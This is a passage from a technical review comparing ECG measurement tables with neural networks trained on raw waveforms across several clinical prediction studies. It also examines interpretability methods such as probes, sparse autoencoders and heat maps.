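*Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms* (Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues, 2024) used the Alberta recordings to compare a neural network given raw waveforms with a model given ECG measurements. The task was to detect 15 heart conditions that hospitals had recorded as diagnoses, and both models were also given the patient's age and sex. The network's AUC was 0.052 higher on average, but the difference varied by condition.

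For atrioventricular block, a delay or failure of the signal between the atria and the ventricles, the two models performed about equally. This is as expected, since the PR interval, which is in the table, measures that delay. The largest difference was 0.118, for mitral stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the left atrium and the left ventricle. No standard ECG measurement defines that condition.

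The network was also 0.071 ahead for ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack that doctors already diagnose from the raised voltage of the ST segment on the ECG. The 22 measurements that Sun and colleagues list for the same cohort include the direction of the ST vector but not the ST voltage in any lead. If Kalmady and colleagues used the same list, the network probably did better because the measurements left out that voltage.

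*On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning* (Zvuloni, Read and colleagues, 2022) used a much longer table, with up to 557 features. The table described the shape of the waves and the variation in time between beats for each lead, and included some clinical variables that patients had reported. The roughly 2.3 million recordings came from a telehealth network in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The study trained a random forest, which averages many separately grown decision trees, on the table and a residual network on the trace.

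The first task was to recognise six rhythm and conduction abnormalities. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most cases with few false alarms. The forest averaged 0.92 and the network 0.91. The test set of 827 recordings had very few examples of some abnormalities, including only 11 of atrial fibrillation on its own, so the results can't show whether either model was slightly better.

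The second task was to predict who would develop atrial fibrillation within five years. It used 1,028,713 recordings, 11,077 of them from people who developed it. The forest had an AUC of 0.86 and the network 0.87. With 2,162 future cases in the test set, this small difference was statistically significant. The forest had self-reported clinical variables that the network did not, so the gap might have been larger if the forest had used measurements alone.

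For age, however, the network was more accurate than the forest, with an R² of 0.83 compared with 0.60 and a mean absolute error of 6.3 years compared with 10.6. Zvuloni and colleagues attribute this to doctors having designed the measurements to diagnose disease, not to estimate age. That explanation fits the results. The forest stopped improving after about 200 features, so more measurements of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap, though a different kind might have.

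The team also repeated the training with fewer recordings. For the six abnormalities, the forest reached its best score with 100,000 recordings, and the network reached its best with 500,000. For future atrial fibrillation, the forest reached 0.85 with 100,000 recordings. The network needed about 700,000 of the 806,000 available to match that score, and only then overtook the forest. For age, the network was more accurate than the forest at every training set size.

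This may help explain a result in the opposite direction. In *Benchmarking Approaches*, Bickmann, Plagwitz and Varghese compared an XGBoost model trained on measurements from the University of Glasgow's program with InceptionTime, a convolutional network for time series. Both models sorted ECGs from the public PTB-XL dataset into normal, heart attack, conduction disturbance, enlarged heart muscle, and ST or T-wave change. On the same recordings, XGBoost had an average AUC of 0.926 and InceptionTime 0.882.

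The researchers had only about 6,150 recordings for developing these models, because the measurements were available for fewer than half of the ECGs. The network's performance also varied by more than 6% between training runs on the same data. Its AUC rose to 0.907 when the researchers used all the recordings, although that figure comes from a larger test set. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

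Bickmann and colleagues suggest that measurements might be missing when the software cannot find the waves, and that networks are more practical for such abnormal ECGs. Their counts provide little evidence for this, since measurements were available for 45% of the normal ECGs and 45% to 48% of each abnormal group. Other comparisons do leave out recordings that are hard to measure. Hughes and colleagues removed 5,260 ECGs that failed Philips's quality check. Sun and colleagues also removed poor-quality ECGs, then tested their network on them separately. Its AUC for one-year mortality fell by only 0.026, but they did not report how the table model performed on those ECGs.

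### Sudden cardiac death

The results conflict most sharply for sudden cardiac death. *Comparing Tree-Based, MLP, and CNN Models for ECG-Based Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction* (Ahola, Vehkaoja and Hernesniemi, 2026) compared models that predicted sudden death within two years, using 460,154 ECGs from 22,482 patients, of whom 1,045 died suddenly. Three models used GE's 12SL measurements and one used the waveform.

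| Input | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 12SL measurements | XGBoost | 0.796 |
| 12SL measurements | Small neural network | 0.792 |
| 12SL measurements | LightGBM, another tree program | 0.789 |
| Waveform | Convolutional network | 0.764 |

The small neural network used the same type of input as the trees and did almost as well, so the waveform network didn't do worse merely because it was a neural network. The researchers also trained every model again to predict the time until death and got similar results.

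The abstract gives no confidence intervals. A rough calculation, counting each patient once, gives a margin of error of just under ±0.02 for each AUC. The real margin could be larger if many of the deaths came more than two years after the ECG. But the models were tested on the same patients, so much of the chance variation would affect them equally, and a gap of 0.03 is probably not due to chance alone.

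The network must have failed to learn some of the information in the waveform, as in the atrial fibrillation test by Beer and colleagues. The dataset has about 20 ECGs per patient, so its 460,154 recordings are much less varied than the same number from different patients would be, and only 1,045 people had the outcome.

Researchers studying sudden deaths around Portland, Oregon, reported the opposite in 2024. They collected ECGs recorded from 1,796 people before a sudden cardiac arrest and from 1,325 living people, at least half of whom had coronary artery disease. Their network had an AUC of 0.889 (0.861 to 0.917), while a conventional ECG risk score had an AUC of 0.712 (0.668 to 0.756). On 714 cases from Ventura County, California, the network's AUC fell to 0.820 and the score's rose to 0.743.

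The two studies asked different questions. The conventional score in Portland counts how many of six warning signs a patient has:

- a resting heart rate above 75
- enlarged heart muscle
- a late change in QRS direction across the chest leads
- an angle of more than 90 degrees between the QRS complex and the T wave
- a long corrected QT interval
- a long interval from the peak of the T wave to its end

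The score records each sign as present or absent, so a corrected QT just above the cut-off counts the same as one far above it. The researchers had also fixed the score in earlier work, while they fitted the network to the Portland patients. Ahola's trees used the measured values and learned from the same patients as the network they beat. The Portland result shows that a network can outperform a score based on six warning signs, but it is little evidence of how a network would compare with a well-trained model given a full table of measurements.

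The Portland design also recruited cases and living controls separately, and the researchers scanned the ECGs from paper and used 2.5 seconds of each lead. Differences in how the two groups were collected could have helped the network. The fall in its AUC in Ventura County is consistent with that, or simply with a different mix of patients. (The network that led researchers to the slurring in lead aVL scored 0.84, in yet another population, so none of these AUCs are directly comparable.)

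### Models that use both inputs

Researchers have also given a single model both the raw waveform and a table of measurements. If software calculates the table from the waveform, the table adds no new information, and a perfect network would predict just as well without it. If adding the table improves predictions, either the network had not learned everything useful in the waveform, or the table included information from another source, such as the patient's age.

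Zvuloni and colleagues fed their best features into the last layers of the network, alongside the learned features. On average, this changed almost nothing:

| Task and score | Table | Network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six abnormalities, area under precision-recall curve | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Future atrial fibrillation, AUC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Age, R² | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The team concludes that the measurements were redundant with what the network had learned. This is convincing for age. The atrial fibrillation result is harder to interpret because the full feature list for that task included clinical variables that are not in the waveform. These should have helped if they were among the 100 features that the team selected, yet the combined model did slightly worse than the network alone. The combined model may have been harder to train. The test shows only that adding the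 features did not improve on the network, and leaves open whether the network had learned anything that the features lacked.

Scagnetto, Barbati and colleagues (2022) did see an improvement in *Deep artificial neural network for prediction of atrial fibrillation*, which predicted atrial fibrillation within three years in patients aged 60 to 90 in Trieste, Italy. On a test set with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, their network had an AUC of 0.755, a model with the ECG machine's measurements plus age and sex had 0.716, and a combined model had 0.783. On a test set with a realistic mix, the network's AUC was 0.762 and the combined model's was 0.771, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.007 between training runs.

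The gain is therefore small and uncertain, and it may not come from the measurements. In Alberta, adding only age and sex to the network raised its AUC for one-year mortality by 0.014. Scagnetto and colleagues also had only 11,064 ECGs from people who later developed atrial fibrillation, and trained on 9,737 of them, so their network may not have learned some of the familiar measurements.

A different kind of combination worked better on the Brazilian data. Zvuloni and colleagues describe an earlier model from their group that first trained a network to recognise current atrial fibrillation in more than a million additional recordings. A random forest then used the learned features to predict future cases. Its AUC was 0.82 with the learned features alone and 0.91 with the engineered ones added. The engineered features may have helped because the network had learned its own for a different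 task and had discarded detail that mattered for predicting future cases.

For many hybrid models, it is unclear how much the measurements and the network each contribute, because the developers never tested them separately. In *Combined Convolutional Neural Network-Transformer Network with Hand-Crafted Features*, Xie, Pal and Chew added measurements such as QRS duration, amplitude and slope to a network and reached an AUC of 0.933 on PTB-XL, but they did not report a score without the measurements. They list two other networks with the same AUC to two decimal places (0.93), neither described as using added measurements.

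### Networks with pretraining

Most networks in the earlier comparisons were trained from random starting weights. Since then, researchers have built ECG foundation models, which first learn general features from very large collections of recordings and are then adapted to a particular task. One of them, ECG-FM, learns by picking the correct content for hidden stretches of the signal from several candidates. This training requires no diagnoses, so it can use unlabelled recordings.

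Do, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models*, compared such models with a table of 166 ECG features. The features came from NeuroKit2, an open-source program, and covered timing, wave shape, frequency content and relations between leads. The study used 100,000 ECGs from Columbia, with ultrasound results for six conditions: an LVEF of 45% or less, a thickened left ventricle, three kinds of valve disease and a weak right ventricle.

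| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| XGBoost with 166 features | 0.802 |
| HuBERT-ECG, a foundation model | 0.818 |
| ECGFounder, a foundation model | 0.823 |
| Residual network trained from scratch | 0.825 |
| ECG-FM | 0.839 |
| ECG-FM with extra pretraining on the Columbia ECGs | 0.851 |

Pretraining did not guarantee an advantage, since two of the three foundation models did no better than a residual network trained from scratch. The best one, after further pretraining on unlabelled ECGs from the same hospital, beat the table by 0.049, roughly double the residual network's lead of 0.023. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a condition is rare, was 0.329 for the table, 0.383 for the residual network and about 0.43 for the adapted foundation model.

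Do's team reports no confidence intervals, so the order of models that differ by only a few thousandths means little. The test data also come from one health system, and the adapted model was trained on ECGs from that system. Its training did not include the test patients' diagnoses, but its extra gain might be smaller elsewhere.

The researchers then gave the adapted model seven further inputs: age, sex, two heart rates, the PR interval, QRS duration and corrected QT. They tried three ways of adding these to the network. None improved the AUC, which was 0.851 without the extra inputs and between 0.847 and 0.849 with them, so even age and sex did not help in this case. *ECGomics* (2026) presents a platform that combines expert-defined measurements with features from ECGFounder, and describes the combination as about as accurate as a network that learns from the waveform alone, and easier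 to interpret.

### Why the results differ

The comparisons show a rough pattern when sorted by the size of the table. The AUCs are for ECG inputs without age or sex added, except that Zvuloni's table included clinical variables.

| Study | Outcome | Inputs in the table | Recordings | Table | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Death within a year | 22 | 1,605,268 | 0.740 | 0.812 |
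| Raghunath and colleagues | Death within a year | 39 | 1,775,926 | 0.772 | 0.822 |
| Do and colleagues | Six structural conditions | 166 | 100,000 | 0.802 | 0.851 |
| Hughes and colleagues | LVEF below 35% | 555 | 40,994 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Zvuloni and colleagues | Future atrial fibrillation | 557 | 1,028,713 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Ahola and colleagues | Sudden cardiac death | 12SL table | 460,154 | 0.796 | 0.764 |

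The network leads by 0.05 to 0.07 when the table has 22 to 166 inputs, and by 0.01 to 0.02 when it has more than 500. This comparison alone is weak evidence that table size matters, because the studies differ in many other ways. However, the Stanford study varied the table size while keeping the patients, outcome and network the same. The network's lead over the trees fell from 0.06 to 0.02 as the table grew, which shows that table size matters at least for low LVEF.

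How well measurements compare with raw waveforms depends on whether the table contains the right measurements for the task. With 556 features, the R² for estimating age was still 0.23 lower than the network's, while the same kind of features matched the network on six abnormalities. A table that includes the PR interval is enough to detect a delay between the atria and ventricles. Mitral stenosis and age have no such measurement, and the waveform helped most with these.

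The number of patients mainly affects the network's performance. Zvuloni's training curves are the best evidence, because only the amount of data changed and the forest did better on small samples for both clinical tasks. The comparisons that the network lost, on PTB-XL and on sudden cardiac death, had few recordings or few people with the outcome. But the network doesn't always need a large sample. At Stanford, it reached 0.94 after training on about 20,000 ECGs, which suggests that a low LVEF changes the trace strongly and consistently.

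Finally, either input can look good when compared with a weak model. The Portland network looked far superior because it was compared with six yes-or-no warning signs. A weaker network can likewise make measurements look better. Sun and colleagues trained Raghunath's network design on the Alberta data and compared it with their own network. With age and sex included, the AUC for one-year mortality was 0.796 for Raghunath's design, 0.826 for their own network, and 0.784 for the table model. The network's lead over the table model was therefore 0.012 or 0.042, depending on which network they used.

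None of these studies compared an adapted foundation model with a commercial table of several hundred measurements. The 0.02 gap for low LVEF was measured with a network design from 2019. If pretraining helped as much at Stanford as it did at Columbia, the waveform's advantage at Stanford would be larger than Hughes and colleagues measured.

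## How much of a trained network the measurements explain

A waveform network and a table model can reach the same AUC while relying on different parts of the ECG, so comparing their predictions does not show what the network has learned. Attia and colleagues therefore compared the measurement table with the 640 learned features and the output of each of the two Mayo Clinic networks, one that estimates age and one that classifies sex.

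The team drew 100,000 ECGs at random from recordings made between 1994 and 2017, separate from those used to train the networks. The patients were 59 years old on average and included people with and without heart disease. GE's software supplied 245 measurements for each ECG. The team fitted the comparison models on half of the recordings and tested them on the other half.

### Predicting a network's output from the table

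The team first trained student models, simpler models that had to predict the network's own estimate, right or wrong, from the 245 measurements. If the network estimated an age of 70 for a 60-year-old, the student had to predict 70. The linear student is

ŷ = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₄₅z₂₄₅

where the z's are the measurements, and least squares sets the weights w and the constant b. The nonlinear student is a small neural network that passes the same numbers through layers of 128 and 64 units:

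ŷ = b + w · ReLU(V ReLU(Wz))

W and V are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This student can represent curved relationships and combinations of measurements, such as a long QRS complex mattering only when the R wave is small.

The score is R², with the network's output in place of the true age or sex.

| Network | Linear student | Nonlinear student | Unexplained by the nonlinear student |
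|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.571 | 0.702 | 0.298 |
| Sex | 0.494 | 0.685 | 0.315 |

(These figures come from the paper's results. Its discussion section swaps the two nonlinear ones.)

The measurements therefore account for about 70% of the variation in each network's output if the student can combine them flexibly. Attia and colleagues take the gap between the two students as evidence that the networks also use the measurements in nonlinear ways. The gap for sex also has a simpler explanation, because the network's output is a probability between 0 and 1 and a straight-line formula cannot level off at those limits.

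With an R² of 0.702, the student can still make sizeable errors. Its typical error is √(1 − 0.702), or about 0.55, times the standard deviation of the network's estimates. If that standard deviation were 12 years, the typical error would be about six and a half years.

### Patterns common to both descriptions

The 640 learned features may contain a measurement even if no single one of them matches it. Heart rate might appear only as the difference between two features, for instance. Canonical correlation analysis searches for such combinations. With X for the learned features and Z for the measurements, it finds the weights a and c that maximise

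ρ = corr(Xa, Zc)

Xa is a weighted sum of the learned features, Zc is a weighted sum of the measurements, and ρ is the correlation between the two sums across recordings. The analysis then finds the next most correlated pair that is unrelated to the earlier pairs, and repeats this until it has 245 pairs.

For the age network, 13 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.85, and eight of those reached 0.9. For the sex network, 15 pairs reached 0.85 and 10 of those reached 0.9. In a sample of 50,000 recordings, the highest correlation between unrelated features would be about 0.2, so chance cannot explain these matches.

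The 245 measurements largely repeat one another. A tall R wave in lead V5, for example, usually comes with a tall one in V6. Attia and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture the most variation, and 14 sums captured 90% of the variation in the table. Fourteen is close to the 13 strongly shared pairs, which suggests that the networks contain most of the table's information.

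This comparison is loose, because the 13 pairs need not correspond to the 14 sums. A pair can agree almost perfectly on something that makes up a tiny share of the variation in the table. The table's 245 measurements can also match at most 245 independent combinations of the 640 learned features. High correlations can therefore show that much of the table is present in the network, but they show little about what else the network contains.

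### Recovering individual measurements

To find out which measurements the networks contain, the team tried to calculate each one from the learned features:

ẑ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄₀x₆₄₀

Here z is a single measurement, such as the QT interval, and the x's are the learned features. When the software takes a measurement in each lead separately, the table below gives the result for the best lead.

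| Measurement | R², age network | R², sex network |
|---|---|---|
| Average RR interval (heart rate) | 0.835 | 0.818 |
| Largest R-wave amplitude | 0.824 | 0.862 |
| T-wave amplitude | 0.774 | 0.794 |
| QRS duration | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| QT interval | 0.620 | 0.604 |
| PR interval | 0.429 | 0.368 |
| T-wave duration | 0.248 | 0.255 |

Although the two networks learned different tasks, heart rate and wave heights are easy to recover from both, and T wave duration is hard to recover from either. Surprisingly, no measurement is easier to recover from the age network than heart rate. Heart rate accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in these patients' ages, so the network cannot encode it simply as a stand-in for age.

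The measurements with low scores depend on landmarks that software locates badly. The PR interval depends on the start of the P wave, and T-wave duration depends on both ends of the T wave. Random error in a measurement limits its R², because nothing in the heart's signal predicts the error. A low score may therefore result from software error. Attia and colleagues suggest instead that each network kept only the features relevant to its task, but this doesn't easily explain why the age network kept heart rate, which carries almost no information about age.

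### What the other 30% could be

The paper's abstract concludes that the networks generate "additional novel features that help achieve superior performance". The three tests don't establish this, because none of them compares the unexplained part of the output with the patient's true age or sex. Suppose the network estimates a patient's age as 66 and the student predicts 60. The six-year difference counts as unexplained whether the patient is 66 or 55. Such differences are useful only if they tend to bring the estimate closer to the true age. Researchers could check whether the student's output and the unexplained difference together predict true age better than the student's output alone.

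The paper's discussion is more cautious than its abstract, and allows for an imprecise vocabulary and false associations as well as new features.

The best support for new features, at least for age, comes from the Brazilian comparison by Zvuloni and colleagues. Their network estimated true age far more accurately than a forest with more than twice as many measurements as the Mayo table, so it must have used age-related information that the forest lacked or failed to use. The Mayo Clinic's network was a different one, but part of its unexplained output is probably informative about age too.

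Imprecise measurements are also a realistic explanation. If the network avoids the measurement errors in the table, a student that relies on the table cannot fully reproduce the network's estimates. The 100,000 ECGs came from the same institution as the networks' training data, so a false association specific to that institution would probably have held in both sets, and none of the three tests would expose it.

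The networks may also have used rhythm. They received all ten seconds of the recording, whereas the table was derived from the median beat and so omits variation between beats. Irregular rhythms such as atrial fibrillation become more common with age, so a network could use that irregularity to estimate age.

Two findings suggest that rhythm is only part of the answer. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained networks on median beats alone. These networks still detected atrial fibrillation with an AUC above 0.95, so an irregular rhythm leaves traces in the shape of the median beat. Zvuloni's table also included variation in the time between beats, but the forest did worse than the network on age.

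Finally, the student may have missed some of what the measurements can explain. It was a small network trained on 50,000 recordings, and GE's program can produce far more than 245 columns. A better student or more columns could only raise the explained share, so the 30% is best read as a rough upper limit on how much of the output the measurements cannot explain.

### A measurement can be present but unused

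Recovering heart rate from the learned features shows that they contain this information, but the network's final layers may not use it. For example, a network might have just two learned features, h₁ and h₂, where h₂ is the heart rate, and estimate age as 20 + 3h₁. A linear model would recover the heart rate perfectly from these features, but changing h₂ would not change the age estimate.

Information about heart rate could easily survive in this way. A filter that responds to QRS complexes responds more often in ten seconds when the heart beats faster, so almost any summary of its output will depend on heart rate. Even an untrained network with random filters might contain this information, but Attia and colleagues did not report testing one as a control.

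Heart rate may also help the age network when combined with other features, even though it is useless alone. For example, the QT interval has to be interpreted relative to heart rate.

Telling these possibilities apart requires an intervention. Researchers could change the spacing of the beats without altering their shape and see whether the estimated age changes. Or they could erase heart rate from the learned features and rerun the final layers. Duan (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, mentions a method for this, LEACE, which removes everything that a linear model could read about a chosen variable. (Another approach is to train a network from the start to avoid the known measurements.)

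### Probing foundation models

The linear models that recovered single measurements are linear probes, and researchers now use the same method on ECG foundation models. According to *MS-ECG-FM* (2026), linear probing is the leading way to compare the quality of what these models have learned. Researchers freeze the foundation model's weights and train only a linear model on its features. A linear model can do little computation, so a good score means the information was already easy to extract from those features.

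*Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) reports such probes for a set of standard ECG measurements, with errors in standardised units. Guessing the average every time would give an error of about 0.80 if the measurements followed a bell curve. Probes on two public foundation models, ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA, had errors of 0.488 and 0.490, and probes on five models that the researchers pretrained themselves had errors between 0.492 and 0.572. A network trained directly to predict the measurements had an error of 0.452. The frozen features therefore contain much of the information in the measurements, even though the models weren't trained to predict them, but a network trained for that task can extract more from the waveform.

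Unlike probing, fine-tuning also changes the foundation model's own weights. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) fine-tuned seven foundation models and one smaller pretrained model to predict measurements. Their average errors for QRS duration were 7.2 to 8.8 ms, compared with 15.5 ms for a simple baseline. For the QRS axis, they were 15 to 21 degrees, compared with 36 degrees for the baseline. A network without pretraining matched the best of these models on QRS duration. These errors reflect what a network can learn to measure, not what it had encoded before fine-tuning. The errors for QRS duration are about as large as the biggest average difference between manufacturers' programs.

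### Splitting a network into nameable features

A probe needs a label for whatever it is meant to find, so it can't discover a pattern that nobody has named. Looking at a network's internal numbers one at a time doesn't help much either, because a network can store more patterns than it has numbers, and a single number then responds to several unrelated patterns.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate these patterns. A sparse autoencoder converts the network's internal numbers x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

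z = TopK(W(x − d) + b)

x̂ = Dz + d

Training sets the weights W and D and the constants b and d so that x̂ is close to x. TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Only a few entries are active at once, so each should ideally stand for a single recognisable pattern.

Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, applied this to CSFM, a foundation model that cuts each lead into 100 ms pieces and describes each piece with 768 numbers. The autoencoder turned these into 8,192 features, with about 128 active for any one piece. Some features have a clear meaning. One is active during the wide, early beats that start in the ventricles but not during the normal beats around them. Another is active on the quivering baseline of atrial fibrillation.

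For each of 16 diagnoses, the team looked for the single feature that best separated patients with the diagnosis from those without it. The average AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the 768 original numbers. This comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder because the team chose the best feature on the same test recordings it used for the score, and the best of 8,192 candidates benefits more from luck than the best of 768.

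*CADENCE* also tests whether predictions depend on these features. The team trained linear models to predict four targets from the foundation model's output, then set the feature that contributed most to each prediction to zero in 80 ECGs per target. The score for left bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal cannot reach the left ventricle by its normal route, fell by 0.62, which cuts the predicted odds almost in half. The scores for a wide QRS complex, age and death within a year fell by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.27. Removing a random feature, or one that represents atrial fibrillation, did not change the scores.

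Removing a feature is a weak intervention because every step from the feature to the prediction is linear. The score falls by exactly what the feature had contributed, so removing the largest contributor is guaranteed to lower it. The team also chose the atrial fibrillation feature to be unrelated to the prediction, so removing it was guaranteed to change nothing. The size of the falls is informative, because it shows that a single feature can account for a substantial share of a prediction.

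Features without a name are the most interesting for the question of hidden signal. Duan and colleagues had a language model describe features from the ECG segments that activated them most, then tested whether each description alone could predict where the feature would be active in other ECGs. On 1,000 features, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65. But the team had first discarded features that were rarely active, weak or spread across leads, which left 2,991 of the 8,192. The discarded features could include a new sign of disease, along with a great deal of noise. Duan and colleagues also note that current knowledge of cardiology limits the naming of features.

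*ECG-InterpBench* covers six foundation models and 49 clinical measurements. It selects the best single autoencoder feature for each measurement on training data, then scores that feature on other patients. These features had an average correlation of only 0.27 to 0.35 with their measurements, depending on the foundation model. All of an autoencoder's features together preserved 80% to 87% of the average correlation that a linear probe achieved on the original numbers. Most measurements are therefore present in these models but spread over many features.

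Duan also replaced the trained autoencoders with random ones. At the tested size of 6,144 features, the average correlation was only 0.03 to 0.09 higher with the trained autoencoders. Any large collection of random combinations would therefore produce much of the match between single features and measurements.

The features also change when the autoencoder starts from different random weights. In the benchmark, features paired by similarity across separate training runs had an average similarity of 0.29 to 0.38 on one large dataset, where 1 would mean identical. An unnamed feature is therefore a poor candidate for a discovery until it appears in more than one run.

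### Heat maps

A heat map addresses a narrower question, which is how much each part of one particular ECG contributed to a network's prediction. One common method, integrated gradients, compares the ECG with a baseline, usually a flat line at zero volts. It moves from the baseline to the real ECG in small steps and records how sensitive the output is to each voltage along the way. The score for voltage i is

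IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the ECG, x̃ is the baseline, f is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the ECG. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̃), the difference between the two outputs.

The scores may not show how parts of the input work together, so they can look like a more complete account of the prediction than they are. For example, if the output is the product of two voltages, with values 2 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the output is 6 and integrated gradients assigns 3 to each voltage. Those scores don't show that the output would be zero if either voltage were zero.

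In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) applied integrated gradients to the Brazilian network that detects six rhythm and conduction abnormalities. They used 200 ECGs with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 normal ones, all from Chinese hospitals. They averaged the attribution scores over each group, lead and heartbeat, whereas many papers show a few hand-picked maps.

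The scores were high in places that matched textbook descriptions. For both atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, lead V1 separated patients from healthy people most clearly, and cardiologists look there for the fine waves of atrial fibrillation. In normal ECGs, the P wave counted strongly against atrial fibrillation, and a T wave pointing in its normal direction counted against left bundle branch block. Results were similar on German recordings from PTB-XL.

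The maps also had limits. In atrial fibrillation, the highest scores fell on the R peaks, but Bender and colleagues could not tell whether the network responded to the peaks' shape or their irregular spacing. In some misclassified recordings, the scores clustered on noise or baseline drift. The maps also changed when the team calculated the scores in other ways.

Part of the problem is the flat baseline. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) point out in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* that no living heart produces a recording of zeros. The formula multiplies each score by xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, the difference between the recording and the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, any point where the ECG is at zero scores zero. A missing P wave leaves a nearly flat stretch, which scores close to zero even if the network relies heavily on the wave's absence.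 A large artefact, by contrast, has its score multiplied by a large voltage. Getnet's team instead uses the person's resting ECG as the baseline, shifted in time to line up with the recording being explained.

### How reliable the maps are

A heat map is hard to check if nobody knows what the network should depend on. Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* by training a network to predict intervals and amplitudes. A network that predicts the height of the R wave, for example, should depend on the R wave.

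They compared nine methods by asking medical experts to judge the maps and by running a perturbation test, which alters the input to check whether the highlighted parts affect the predictions. Some methods were clearly inferior, but the best one depended on the measurement. The experts' judgments also differed considerably from the perturbation results, so a map that looks right to a doctor may miss the parts of the ECG that drive the output.

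Storås and colleagues recommend trying several methods to find the most suitable one. This is workable for R-wave height but much harder for an outcome like sudden cardiac death, where there is no known answer to check the maps against.

Arends and colleagues ran a larger evaluation, with 12 methods and nine diagnoses. They trained ten networks for each diagnosis on the same data, varying only the random starting weights.

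| Test | Expected from a faithful method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare maps from the ten networks | Similar maps | Average correlation 0.52, ranging from 0.29 (Guided GradCAM) to 0.82 (SmoothGrad) |
| Replace a network's weights with random ones | No resemblance to the original map | Resemblance vanished for most methods, but not for Saliency, SmoothGrad or Guided Backpropagation |
| Disturb the 30% of points with the highest scores | A steep fall in AUC | AUC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and about 0.75 for most methods, but only to 0.92 for GradCAM |

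SmoothGrad did best on two tests and failed the other, possibly because its maps partly follow the outline of the heartbeat, which is the same for every network. That would make the maps look consistent across networks, and would also keep them similar after a network lost everything it had learned.

As Arends and colleagues acknowledge, networks that start from different weights can learn different, equally accurate ways to detect the same condition. The correlation between the ten networks could therefore be low even if each map is correct for its own network. But a researcher who wants to learn about the heart would still have ten different answers.

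Doctors' opinions of the maps are mixed. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025), medical professionals preferred them to pictures of how the ECG would have to change, because the maps more clearly matched how they read ECGs. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, by Storås, Andersen and colleagues, collected doctors' feedback on maps from a network that predicts sex, and concludes that these maps gave doctors no meaningful information.

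### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly reliable map would not show which feature the network uses. Arends and colleagues note that a highlighted T wave could mean that the network responds to the QT interval, the height of the T wave or its shape.

The maps in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* illustrate the problem. The network distinguishes male from female ECGs with over 90% accuracy, and its maps highlight the downward slope of the R wave, which the paper presents as a crucial feature for determining sex. But if two R waves are equally wide, the taller one has the steeper slope, and in Attia and colleagues' data the largest R-wave amplitude alone separated men from women with an AUC of 0.68. The highlighted slope might therefore be a new sign or just reflect the familiar height of the wave. *Generative counterfactual framework for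 explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) makes the same criticism of common methods. One response is morphing, which alters the waveform itself and tracks the prediction.

When a model's inputs are measurements instead of voltages, its importance scores apply to named features. Researchers can then compare the model's ranking of the measurements with a statistical ranking or with cardiologists' criteria. In *Feature Contributions to ECG-based Heart-Failure Detection*, Sbrollini, Leoni and colleagues made the statistical comparison for a network that used 42 ECG features to detect new heart failure after a heart attack. The correlation between a feature's importance to the network and its individual AUC was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

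That result is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. The study had only 58 pairs of ECGs. The features' individual AUCs ranged from 0.23 to 0.82, and a feature with an AUC of 0.23 is as informative as one with 0.77, because a network can reverse its direction. Correlating importance with the raw AUC treats the 0.23 feature as the least useful. A network may also rely on a feature only in combination with others, which individual AUCs cannot capture.

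Getnet and colleagues describe another study in which two ranking methods agreed strongly with the features cardiologists use to diagnose conduction abnormalities. Agreement is easier to reach for these abnormalities because cardiologists define them largely by measurements such as QRS duration. A ranking of measurements cannot reveal hidden signal, however strong the agreement, because it can only include measurements already in the table.

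## Training a network to avoid the known measurements

Researchers use probes and student models to examine a network after training, when it has already mixed familiar measurements with anything new. Beer and colleagues instead train a network to predict a label while penalizing it if its learned features are statistically related to a chosen set of known ones. If the learned features still predict the label, they must contain information beyond those known features.

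Tom Beer's summary of the work, *Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery*, describes the intended use as a repeated search. Researchers would train an unrestricted network, see which parts of the signal it responds to, and define measurements from those parts. They would then train a second network to avoid those measurements, and repeat the process until a network finds nothing useful.

### Measuring dependence

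Correlation is too weak a measure of dependence for this penalty. Suppose a known feature is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a learned feature is its square. Their correlation is zero, although the known feature completely determines the learned one. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Greenfeld and Shalit, 2019) starts from a stricter condition, that two variables are independent if their covariance stays at zero whatever bounded, continuous functions we apply to each of them. In this example, squaring the known feature makes its covariance with the learned feature positive.

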